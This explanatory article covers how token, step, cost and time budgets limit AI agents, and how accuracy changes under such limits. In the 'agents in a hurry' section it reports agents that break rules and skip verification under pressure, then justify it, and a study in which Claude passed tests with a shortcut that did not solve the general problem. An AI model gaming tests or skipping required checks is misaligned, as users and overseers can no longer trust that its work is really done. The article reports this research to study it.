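# Thinking budgets and step limits for AI agents: speed, accuracy and the comparison with human time pressure

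## What budgets limit in an AI agent and how they are enforced

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a file reader or a command line, takes in the result, and continues until it stops or a program stops it. Anyone who runs an agent can limit how much text it reasons in, how many steps it takes, how much of the conversation it works from, and how much money and time it uses. Each of these limits is a budget. Smaller budgets usually make agents faster or cheaper, and since 2025 researchers have been studying their other effects, particularly whether errors rise and whether agents stop checking their work. Psychologists know a similar problem in people, the speed–accuracy trade-off, in which errors regularly rise when people make the same decision faster.

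Most budgets count tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes (an English word is usually one or two tokens). Most current agents use reasoning models, which write out reasoning before they answer or act. Providers charge for these thinking tokens as they do for other output, even when they hide the text from the customer.

### One bug fix and its limits

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, includes a small repair job that shows where each budget applies. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. On its first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On its second, it opens auth.ts and the test file. On its third, it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The agent then sends a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. The full record of such a run, with its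 reasoning, tool calls and results, is called its trajectory.

A limit on thinking tokens shortens the agent's deliberation within a turn about what might have caused the three failures, but it doesn't limit the number of turns. It would matter most at the start of this job because, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the first request after a user's message typically involves most of the reasoning, and later requests that only process tool results may involve none. A limit on total tokens covers the thinking as well as the commands, the test output and the contents of both source files.

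A step limit counts turns. A limit of two would stop this run after the agent had read the files but before it had changed anything. A limit of three would let the agent finish, but only because it made the edit and ran the tests a second time in the same turn. That second test run is the agent's only check of its own work, or self-verification. If it had come one turn later, a limit of three would have stopped the agent after the repair but before the check.

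The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is a different sort of limit because filling it need not end a run. In a long job, it fills up with old test output and files the agent read earlier. Anthropic's software then replaces the older messages with a summary, and the agent keeps working. The company warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so the agent may continue without, for example, the instruction that told it which files to leave alone.

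Running an agent costs more than you would expect from counting only new tokens, because each request sends the conversation so far back to the model. Anthropic's software has a dollar limit and a step limit, both off unless the developer sets them. A run that hits either limit returns an error code and no final text, though the developer can resume the session with a higher limit. Programs can check the code later to tell unfinished jobs from finished ones.

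Budgets can also limit time. Docker's agent tool lets users cap both the cost of a session and the time that the agents spend working. A slow test suite can take minutes but use hardly any tokens, so a time limit can end a run that is within every other budget. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, estimate the cost of waiting by dividing the number of tokens a model generates by its speed, then multiplying the resulting time by the mean US hourly wage, $33.54. By that formula, a run that generates 60,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes ten minutes and costs $5.59 in waiting time, which can easily exceed the bill for the tokens. The formula counts all waiting time at the full wage, so it overstates the cost for anyone who does something else in the meantime.

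### Four ways of asking for haste

Two agents with the same nominal budget can face quite different conditions, depending on how the limit is applied. Four methods are in use, and much of the disagreement about small budgets comes from assuming that results from one method hold for the others.

The bluntest method is the hard cap, in which an outside program cuts the model off. The step and dollar limits above are hard caps. So is Anthropic's max_tokens setting, which truncates a response at a given length; it applies to each request separately, so it does not limit the cost of a whole run. The model need not know that a hard cap exists, and whatever it would have written next is lost. This can make accuracy scores misleading when unfinished responses are counted as wrong. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) reports tests of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on problems from the 2024 and 2025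 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Responses still unfinished at 34,000 tokens counted as wrong. The unmodified model was right in 13.3% of its responses and hit the cap in the other 86.7%. Every response that finished was therefore correct, but a reader who saw only the accuracy would conclude that the model was bad at these problems.

Makers can instead train a model to do shorter or longer work according to an effort setting, a named level such as low or high. The setting doesn't interrupt the model. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and at low effort Claude still thinks about problems that are hard enough. At lower levels Claude also tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call and act without first explaining its plan. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, may also skip searches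 and checks when it runs at low effort with a long agent prompt.

A third method is to tell the model how much of its budget is left. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown that Claude receives as it works. In its example, a developer allows 100,000 tokens for a security audit of some code. The model uses 5,000 on thinking and a first command, leaving 95,000. The command's output takes 2,800 and the next round of thinking and commands takes 4,000, leaving 88,200. A second batch of output takes 1,200 and the final report takes 6,000, leaving 81,000 unused. The countdown subtracts each token only once, no matter how often the developer's program resends the conversation.

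This budget is advisory. Claude may exceed it when stopping would do more harm than continuing, and Anthropic tells developers who need a hard limit to set max_tokens as well. The advantage of an advisory budget is that the agent can wrap up and report what it has found instead of stopping halfway through an edit. This depends on budget awareness, the agent's ability to estimate how much budget it has left and how much the task still needs. A countdown shows the agent what is left, but the agent must still estimate what the task needs.

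Last, someone can tell the model that time is short. This deadline is stated in the prompt and may or may not reflect a real limit. Anthropic suggests similar wording for routine turns, "Answer directly without deliberating", but adds that it does not reliably reduce thinking on Haiku 5.5. Wording can have a large effect on some models. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on six coding tasks. With a plain prompt, the model wrote a median of 55 thinking tokens. A prompt that called for deep thinking increased its reasoning about 15-fold, and one that called for several approaches increased it about 17-fold, though with so few tasks the uncertainty is wide (4- to 34-fold for the first). All 72 runs succeeded, with or without the extra text. Those prompts encouraged longer work, so the results do not establish that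 asking for speed would reduce reasoning by as much.

Developers often combine these methods without noticing. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* documents a single field where users can type "low" or "high" for models from many companies. Docker's tool passes the word to OpenAI's reasoning models as a trained effort level. For Claude models that take token budgets on Amazon's Bedrock service, it converts "low" to a budget of 2,048 thinking tokens and "high" to 16,384. It uses the same scale to set numbers for local models running on the llama.cpp and vLLM engines. For xAI's Grok and Mistral's models, it accepts the word but never sends it.

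### How makers produce effort settings

Two projects from early 2025 supplied the basic techniques. In *s1*, from January, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing. When the model reaches its limit of thinking tokens, a program inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model must answer from the thinking it has done so far. To make the model think longer, the program suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait". In *L1*, from March, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck wrote the desired length into the prompt and trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that were correct and close to that length.

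Such a push is necessary because ordinary training for reasoning does not reward brevity. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the standard recipe gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and does not score the reasoning that led to it. A model that needs 20,000 tokens to reach the correct answer therefore gets the same reward as one that needs 500.

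Sun and colleagues compare how developers have since dealt with this, and the methods have little in common beyond the label. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by interrupting the reasoning as the model runs, much as s1 did. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained specialist models under different length penalties and context windows, then trained one model to reproduce what the specialists do, a process called distillation. Moonshot AI gave each training problem its own token budget and penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding it. In agent tasks the count includes the text of tool calls, so the model cannot avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into its commands. Kimi K3 users can choose low, high or max effort, and Moonshot AI's *Reasoning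 Effort* lists max as the default.

Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has a continuous effort setting instead of fixed levels. A system message specifies the effort, and according to Raschka, training applied a penalty to each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Thinking effort* gives the range as 0 up to, but not including, 1, with presets at 0.3 (low), 0.6 (medium), 0.9 (high) and 0.99 (xhigh). The company cautions that a higher value does not guarantee a longer or more accurate response on any given try.

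Anthropic documents how Claude's thinking behaves more than how it was trained. Thinking in current models is adaptive, meaning that the model determines on each request whether to think and for how long, and the effort level influences both. Developers now choose one of five effort levels instead of setting a number of thinking tokens. The default is high on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Even at a constant effort level, the model tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

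Sun and colleagues conclude that, where makers have disclosed their training methods, effort levels mostly come from rewards that depend on length, and that nothing in such training ensures that a higher level will solve every task a lower one solves.

DeepSeek-AI (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, gives the fullest public account of one of these rewards. A line in the system prompt sets an effort level from 1 to 100, and the public service offers levels 50, 75 and 100 under the names low, high and max. In training, the model produces several responses to each problem at each effort level. Each response loses reward in proportion to its reasoning tokens, with a larger penalty per token at lower effort, and is compared only with others at the same level. The average response on AIME 2026 grew from 4,600 tokens at effort 25 to 11,400 at effort 100.

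### What a price on tokens does

Strip these schemes down and the simplest training objective is

reward = correctness − λ × tokens used

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ (lambda) is the price of a token. Write p(n) for the chance that the answer is right after n tokens of work. The expected reward is then p(n) − λn. One more token raises the first term by whatever it adds to the chance of being right, and lowers the total by λ. With diminishing returns, the best place to stop is where the two are equal: p′(n) = λ, with p′(n) standing for the gain from the next token. Stop, in other words, when the next token adds less than λ to the chance of being right.

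To illustrate the rule with an invented problem, suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right if it answers at once, and that thinking raises this towards a ceiling of 90%. After n tokens of thinking, its chance is p(n) = 0.9 − 0.6e^(−n/2000). The chance initially rises at a rate of 30 percentage points per thousand tokens, and that rate halves about every 1,400 tokens.

| Price of 1,000 tokens, in percentage points | Tokens before stopping | Chance of being right |
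|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9,210 | 89% |
| 3 | 4,605 | 84% |
| 6 | 3,219 | 78% |
| 15 | 1,386 | 60% |
| 30 | 0 | 30% |

The first tenfold rise in the price halves the work and lowers accuracy by about five points. The second eliminates thinking and lowers accuracy by 54 points. The accuracy lost by shortening a run therefore depends on where the model started on the curve, and even if one cut barely reduces accuracy, the next may reduce it much more.

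Each time the per-token penalty doubles, the response shortens by the same number of tokens, 1,386 in this example, until none are left. DeepSeek's engineers use this property. They assume that the benefit of further reasoning falls exponentially, and they make the per-token penalty fall exponentially as the effort number rises, so equal increases in effort should add roughly equal numbers of tokens. They present this as a local approximation. They also cap the total penalty, and once a response reaches that cap, further tokens add no penalty and the stopping rule no longer applies.

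The same token penalty affects easy and hard problems very differently. Suppose a second problem has the same floor and ceiling, but progress is three times slower, so the first tokens add 10 points per thousand. With a penalty of 3 points per thousand tokens, the model should work longer on this problem than on the easier one, using 7,224 tokens instead of 4,605. With a penalty of 15 points, it should give up on the harder problem immediately but still spend 1,386 tokens on the easier one. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) addresses this by reducing the penalty on correct responses when the model rarely solves the problem, though a response that reaches the maximum length without finishing always receives the full penalty.

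A length penalty also causes difficulty on problems the model can't solve, because the model can then improve its reward only by failing in fewer tokens. One remedy is to penalize length only when the answer is correct. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites an earlier method, Short-RL, as evidence that this can make training more stable.

The rule describes the behaviour that such a reward favours, averaged over many training problems. A model does not necessarily calculate p′(n) as it works, and it can learn a crude version of the rule, such as stopping after the first plausible result.

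A token penalty can also discourage checking. Suppose that rerunning the tests uses 800 tokens and, in one run out of fifty, reveals a fault that the agent then repairs. The check adds two points to the chance of success. At a penalty of 0.3 points per thousand tokens, the agent loses 0.24 points by checking, so the check is well worth running. At 3 points per thousand, it loses 2.4 points, and the expected reward is higher without the check. A more capable model gains even less from checking because it leaves fewer faults to find.

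## Four views of what a smaller budget does

The arithmetic above implies that an agent is sensible to skip a check that would use a lot of its budget. People who sell, study and use agents disagree about whether smaller budgets lead to such sensible choices. Four views are common, and some people hold more than one.

### A trade-off for the user to settle

Model providers generally present a smaller budget as a predictable trade of accuracy for speed and lower cost, and let the user choose how much to trade. *Exstill* (2026), a technical paper, describes this practice as universal among providers. It reports that OpenAI's reasoning models accept effort levels from none to max, and that the lowest thinking level on Google's Gemini minimises delay and cost. In its example, raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 lifts the model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1%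 to 76.3% but uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

The fullest case for this view is in Anthropic's guide to effort for Claude users. Someone who wants to spend less can switch to a smaller, less capable model or keep the same model and lower its effort. According to the guide, lowering effort cuts the time the model spends planning, exploring options, rereading and verifying, but doesn't reduce its judgement, reasoning ability or pattern recognition. This is why a frontier model at low or medium effort often outperforms an older one at high or maximum effort.

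The guide illustrates this with a company that wants to know why customers left last quarter. A small model at high effort finds patterns but misses a price change halfway through the quarter, so the user has to explain and ask again. A frontier model at medium effort accounts for the price change and finishes in one pass, so the completed task costs less even though the model's tokens cost more.

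Anthropic suggests finding the right effort level by running a regular task at the default, noting how long it takes and how much needs revising, and then trying one level lower. Missed instructions and long jobs that end too soon are signs that the level is too low.

Those signs also limit what "intact" can mean, because a model that can spot a fault in a file will still miss it if it never reopens the file. Lower effort also saves some tokens by taking up the user's time. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at lower effort Claude tends to ask for more context instead of using tokens to work something out.

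Choosing the point is also hard, because a user can't tell from a successful run whether a cheaper one would have succeeded too. Sun and colleagues call effort a credence good, the economists' term for something whose value buyers can't judge even after they have used it. Anthropic's advice to repeat the task one level down helps with recurring work, but few people will do the same job twice to find out whether they overpaid.

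### A different way of working

Sun and colleagues argue that effort also changes how an agent approaches a task, so more effort can be worse. In their tests, agents at higher effort checked their own work more and were more likely to look for an existing answer instead of working one out, and neither habit suits every task. Anthropic's guide partly supports this, saying that with too much effort, the work can spread beyond what the user asked for, and the model may reach a correct answer, keep checking it and then abandon it.

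Researchers who study overthinking make a similar case about reasoning without tools. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes an experiment that suppressed words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in a small model's reasoning. The responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter with very little loss of accuracy. On this view, much of the reasoning that a smaller budget removes is unhelpful, and some of it is harmful.

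Training a model to work harder can fail to improve its results on some tasks because the length-based rewards described earlier act on averages. The model learns to write more wherever doing so increases its reward over the whole set of training problems. DeepSeek's method compares responses only within an effort level, so it never compares a high-effort failure with a low-effort success on the same problem.

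Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks at low effort. At high effort it solves 15 of the tasks it had failed but fails seven that it had solved, for a total of 68. The reward has risen, but it doesn't treat those seven failures differently from any others. To guarantee that high effort keeps every low-effort success, a developer would have to reward that directly.

Chance can also produce such losses. If an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time at low effort and 90% at high effort, the low-effort attempt will succeed and the high-effort one will fail in 8% of paired runs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their lost tasks as observed reversals. Showing that more effort hurts on a given task requires many runs at both levels.

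### Agents in a hurry

Some users who audited the logs of their coding sessions in 2026 concluded that an agent short of budget behaves like a hurried person, cutting corners, skipping checks and stopping before the job is done.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) gives the most developed account of why this might happen. It uses "agentic pressure" for the situation in which an agent's acceptable options shrink while the consequences of failure grow. For example, an agent that must verify its work before delivering it may have too few steps left to do both, so it must either fail the task or skip the verification. Jiang and Tang argue that an agent with a strong directive to be helpful will tend to treat refusal as failure, break the rule and then justify the violation fluently. The agent still knows the rule, so repeating it in the prompt may not help much.

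They separate this from pressure written into a prompt, such as an urgent command, though they also list a user's urgency as something that can add to it. Their account fits hard caps and countdowns better than effort settings, because an agent at low effort has no approaching limit. Even a hard cap gives an agent no reason to hurry if the agent has not been told about it.

Anthropic's research on emotion concepts inside Claude suggests a possible internal link between a shrinking budget and an agent's behaviour. The researchers identified a pattern of activity in the model that they labelled "desperate". The Decoder reports that this activity rose during a coding task in which Claude had to write a function that added up a list within an unrealistically short time. After failed attempts, Claude found a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Cheating became more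 common when the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, and less common when they steered the model towards calm. The time limit applied to the function, not to Claude, so the example is closer to frustration than to haste. However, *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a newsletter article on the same research, reports that the pattern also becomes active when the model recognises that it is rapidly using up its token budget. It remains unclear how often the activity grows strong enough in ordinary work to change what an agent does.

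A smaller budget may also make agents easier to sway with nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that the strongest models were less affected by nudges when they reasoned more, and warns that deployments with tight resources may therefore be more vulnerable.

### A likeness in words only

Sceptics reply that a model has no clock, stress or fatigue, so calling it hurried describes little more than the observer's impression. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) makes this point precisely in a study of how people and models apply rules when the wording and the purpose conflict, as when a blind man brings a well-trained guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. A time limit can change a person's verdict by leaving less time to deliberate, but telling a model to be quick imposes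 no such limit. A model that ignores the instruction may therefore be showing good judgement, while one that reacts as people do would only be imitating them. Models responded differently to the instruction, and the human pattern was clearest in those with fewer parameters.

This argument covers deadlines that exist only in the prompt. A hard cap on thinking tokens takes away tokens the model could have used. To extend the argument to real cuts, sceptics have to argue about what thinking tokens are.

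In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that models do better when they write intermediate text before an answer, but deny that readers can treat the text as a record of how the model got there. Training usually scores only the answer, so it doesn't reward sound reasoning in the text. In one set of experiments, the group trained models to find paths through mazes using the written steps of a standard search algorithm, which let them check every step the models later wrote. Whether the steps were valid was only loosely correlated with whether the path was correct. Models trained on steps from other mazes did as well as models trained on the matching steps, or better.

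Kambhampati and colleagues also reject length as a measure of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote enormously long traces when the "maze" was open space with nothing in the way. They suggest thinking of the text as an addition to the prompt:

P(correct answer | task + added text) > P(correct answer | task)

The added text has to make a correct answer more likely, but it need not mean anything to a human reader. So cutting it could reduce accuracy without being anything like interrupting a train of thought.

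They make an exception for tool calls, which have effects outside the model. This matters for agents because a test run in the trajectory is good evidence that the model checked something, whereas the words "let me double-check" in its reasoning are poor evidence. Counting test runs is therefore a useful way to audit an agent for carelessness. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a related paper from the same group, advises similar caution about safety monitoring that relies on reading the thinking.

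### Replies to the sceptics

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite position. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he said that the model behind the company's unit distance proof "is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed an earlier critical study by Apple researchers as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. His objection about obsolete models has some force, because much of the critical evidence comes from small or specially trained models, and the researchers interviewed for the article agreed that such findings may not carry over to the newest systems. But a correct proof doesn't show that the text before it faithfully records how the model reached it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the magazine that the method works, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside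 the model and much of it can be removed without loss.

Others answer that it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard than people, who also report their own thinking unreliably. In a statistics blog post, *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, Jessica (2026) calls this bad logic because two imperfect reports may come from quite different processes.

The most substantial reply considers only the length of the text, not its meaning. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared how long people spent on a problem with how many tokens a model wrote. They counted tokens because processing time depends on the hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. In the version published in PNAS in November 2025, which covered seven kinds of task, the correlation averaged 0.57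 among problems of the same kind and reached 0.97 between kinds (1 would be perfect). The second figure is high, but it is based on only seven points, one for each kind of task.

Three critical letters followed in the same journal. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and, in one condition, removed it. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. They suspect that models write more on hard problems because their training data paired hard problems with long solutions. However, some of the tasks were as simple as adding one- or two-digit numbers, and shortening the reasoning should have little effect on problems that a model can solve immediately. De Varda's group answered that the similarity is at the "rational" level, meaning that people and models both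 use more reasoning on problems that demand more, though they may do so by entirely different means.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. The match between the models' token counts and human response times stayed almost the same, and in 47 of 48 comparisons the models wrote more on the type of sum that people find harder. Some of those differences were very small, and on arithmetic the effort setting barely changed the number of tokens, so it had little chance to affect the match. Later results vary by task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a match for problems about finding the best explanation, even after allowing for the length of the question. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match for invented words, although one model, o4-mini,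 did show it.

All of this work looks at which problems take longest when people and models work at their own pace. The two could match closely on this and still behave very differently when their time is cut.

### Where the views part

Several of these positions can be true together. Providers' curves show averages, which can rise even when agents fail some tasks they previously solved. Jiang and Tang say that agentic pressure is not a psychological state, so a sceptic could accept everything they observe about skipped checks. The users' complaint of carelessness is close to Anthropic's description of low effort, which includes less verification, although providers present this as a fair exchange.

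The views disagree about how regularly errors rise as the budget shrinks. If a budget is a simple trade-off, average accuracy should decline along a predictable curve, and repeated runs should show few tasks that the agent does better on a smaller budget. Jiang and Tang's account suggests that the curve instead breaks at the point where the budget is too small for the agent to both do the work and check it. Researchers also disagree about what the setting does. Hu and Wang conclude that it acts as a ceiling the model seldom reaches, while Sun and colleagues, who tested different models, liken it to a multiplier that lengthens the model's work on easy and hard tasks alike.

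A smaller budget might cut checking first, because checks come late and a job can look finished without them. Anthropic lists verification alongside planning and exploring, but doesn't suggest that it suffers most. A hard cap would remove checks because they come late, whereas an agent at low effort would have to skip them itself. Counting checks isn't enough to show how much this matters, since skipping one does harm only when there was a fault to find.

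An agent may also behave differently because it believes its budget is short. To isolate this effect, researchers can give two agents the same real budget and tell one of them that its budget has almost run out. If that agent rushes, the belief itself has an effect. Sceptics could explain this result as imitation, because models learn from human writing, in which people who hear that time is short tend to hurry. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that human-sounding reasoning may be imitation of this kind.

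Whether a smaller budget affects a model the way time pressure affects people may depend on the type of budget. Psychologists often explain hasty errors by a lower decision threshold, meaning that a person commits to an answer on less evidence. A model trained with a penalty on tokens could learn something similar, since a higher penalty makes it worth stopping at a lower chance of being right. A hard cap stops the model whether or not it has reached its threshold, so its answers may be worse even though the threshold hasn't changed.

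## Accuracy when thinking is cut short

Hard caps are easiest to study on single questions, where the model has no tools to call and no later turn in which to recover if the cap cuts its reasoning short.

Write F(B) for the share of responses that finish within a cap of B tokens, p for the accuracy of those responses, and g for the accuracy of the answers that the model has to give early. Then

accuracy at cap B = F(B) × p + (1 − F(B)) × g

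Suppose the model is right 90% of the time when it finishes, and otherwise has to guess among four options, so p = 0.9 and g = 0.25. If 40% of responses finish, accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 51%. If 90% finish, it is 83.5%. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of responses that finish adds 6.5 points to accuracy. The model reasons equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often it is cut off.

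Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, checked the formula on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Under a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. For unfinished responses, a program searched the text for an answer and, if it found none, took the last number; 31.8% of these were right. The formula gives 56.9%, which matches the measured accuracy exactly because the formula is an identity when all three quantities come from the same responses. The group also used it to predict accuracy across several caps from samples of only 50 problems, with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points.

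Neither p nor g is constant. Easy problems tend to need less reasoning, so accuracy among the responses that finish under a tight cap overstates the model's overall accuracy. Only 1.4% of Qwen3-8B's responses finished within 256 tokens, and all of them were right. The value of g depends heavily on how the tester extracts an answer from unfinished reasoning.

### Why a little thinking can be worse than none

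Many reasoning models can also answer directly. If d is the accuracy of direct answers, thinking under a cap does better only when

F(B) > (d − g) / (p − g)

With the values above and d = 0.7, thinking is more accurate than answering directly only if more than 69% of responses finish. If only 40% finish, accuracy is 51% with thinking and 70% without it, because in the other 60% the model runs out of tokens before it turns its reasoning into an answer.

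A direct answer can still include some working, and Qwen3-8B's direct answers averaged 152 tokens at the 512-token cap. They were right 93.1% of the time, compared with 56.9% when the model thought first. Thinking didn't catch up until the cap reached 2,048 tokens. On MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems, direct answers were still ahead at 2,048 tokens, by 68.4% to 54.8%. At 4,096 tokens, thinking led by 71.0% to 68.6%.

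A bigger model can do worse than a smaller one under the same token cap. Nie and colleagues found that, with a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% on GSM8K when it answered directly but 18.4% when it thought first. It reasons at greater length than the 8B model, and only 0.7% of its thinking responses finished within the cap.

The same thing happens with questions about images. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a 38-billion-parameter model on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. Without thinking, the model scored 68.9%. With thinking, it scored 61.6% under a cap of 1,024 tokens, 67.7% at 2K, 72.3% at 4K, 75.2% at 8K and 76.0% at 16K. Thinking therefore improved accuracy only once the cap was somewhere between 2K and 4K. The average response with thinking was just 1,272 tokens long, but some were much longer, and those are the ones a cap cuts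 off. When the developers banned words such as "wait" instead of capping the length, the average response fell to 1,040 tokens, but accuracy fell only to 74.1%, well above the 61.6% under the 1,024-token cap.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 kinds of basic problem, such as sorting a list or finding its median. The accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model that usually wrote about 6,000 tokens per problem, fell from 72.2% to 53.5% under a limit of 1,024 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell from 69.5% to 44.3%. (The paper's introduction gives a drop "from 72% to 44%", which mixes the first model's score without the limit and the second model's score with it.) Plain Phi-4, which has no special training in long reasoning, averaged only 379 tokens and scored 78.9%, higher than either reasoning model did even without the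 limit.

### Concise models lose less

How tight a cap is depends on how much the model normally writes. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, let six models answer four sets of competition maths problems with practically unlimited room. They then simulated caps from 1K to 32K tokens by marking every longer response wrong. Three of the models show the range:

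| Model | Average tokens, no cap | Accuracy, no cap | 32K | 16K | 8K | 2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8,619 | 89.4% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 18,099 | 92.2% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 7.8% |

Qwen 3.6 Plus is the most accurate of the six models with no cap and the least accurate with a 2K cap. An 8K cap lowers Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 17 points, even though the cap is well above the model's average length. Average length doesn't fully predict accuracy under a cap, though. Step-3.5-Flash averaged 13,907 tokens but had the best score at 2K, 40.9%, because it wrote far less on the easier problems than on the hard ones.

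Marking every long response wrong sets g to zero, which is probably too harsh. Zeng and colleagues also ran a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, under a real cap of 2,048 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its responses hit the cap. Since fewer than 7% finished, most of the correct answers must have come from responses that were cut off, and at least a quarter of the cut-off responses must already have contained the right answer. The simulated figures are better read as a worst case, in which nobody looks for an answer in unfinished text.

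The same group trained Qwen3-4B to reason more briefly. One version averaged 2,026 tokens, almost the same as the model under the hard cap, and kept an accuracy of 62.3%. Unlike the capped model, it could still write up to 8,192 tokens on a problem that needed them, which is much of the reason to prefer training a model to be brief over imposing a hard cap.

### Giving the answer its own room

Some of the lost accuracy comes from making the reasoning and the answer share one token budget. Nie and colleagues took 106 hard MATH-500 problems on which Qwen3-8B had reached a limit of 1,024 tokens while still thinking. The model got 10.4% right with no further tokens. It got 35.8% right when they passed the same unfinished reasoning to a second call of the model, with a separate budget for the answer.

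In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They stopped each model's reasoning at various points and always asked for its answer in a separate call.

| Thinking allowed, in tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% |
| 500 | 65.5% |
| 1,000 | 70.1% |
| 2,000 | 73.1% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% |
| 8,000 | 76.2% |
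| 32,000 | 77.2% |
| 64,000 | 77.1% |

Here even 500 tokens of thinking give much better accuracy than none. This doesn't contradict the results on Qwen3 and Skywork-R1V3, because the reasoning no longer uses up tokens needed for the answer, and a model that isn't allowed to think has to choose an option immediately instead of working briefly towards it.

The averages combine questions that need very different amounts of thinking. With thinking capped at 1,500 tokens, accuracy on the medical exam questions in MedQA was 94.1%, one point below the result for full reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same cap lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 72.9%. A cap chosen from the medical results would therefore be too low for the science questions.

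Wang and colleagues also gave the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a model that chooses among options without writing any reasoning. On questions where the cap had interrupted the original model, Jev got 65.0% right and the original model 57.0% when both saw only about the last 1,000 tokens of the reasoning. This suggests that interrupted reasoning can contain more useful material than the model that wrote it uses. However, Jev also did better with no reasoning to look at, averaging 68.0% over all the questions against the original model's 53.4%, so part of its lead comes from its own knowledge.

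### When planning and checking pay for themselves

A check is worth running only if it raises accuracy more than spending the same tokens on further thinking would. Suppose a check takes 500 tokens, repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones. Those figures are invented, but the accuracy figures below are based on the averages in the table above. After 500 tokens of thinking, accuracy is 65.5%. The check would repair about 3.5 points' worth of answers and spoil about 0.7, for a gain of 2.8. Another 500 tokens of thinking would gain 4.6, so more thinking is the better choice. By 4,000 tokens, further thinking adds so little that the check is better. It would gain about 1.8 points, while even another 4,000 tokens of thinking would gain only 1.2.

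Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, looked for such a crossover using 1,000 questions about company finances, each requiring at least two steps of arithmetic. They compared two systems built on GPT-5.4 mini at 14 budgets from 250 to 42,000 tokens. The simple system retrieves some evidence and answers in a single call. The elaborate one must plan its search before it retrieves evidence and drafts an answer. A checker then tests the draft's sources, arithmetic and units without access to the correct answer. With larger budgets, the elaborate system can also write more drafts and repair faulty ones. Prompts count toward the budget, but each prompt token counts as about a sixth of an output token because it is cheaper.

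At 250 and 500 tokens, neither system could answer any questions. At 1,000, the simple system got 180 questions right and the elaborate one got only one, because its required plan left no room for an answer. At 1,500, the elaborate system led by 24% to 20.6%. It stayed ahead at every larger budget, with scores of about 44% and 40% at 42,000 tokens.

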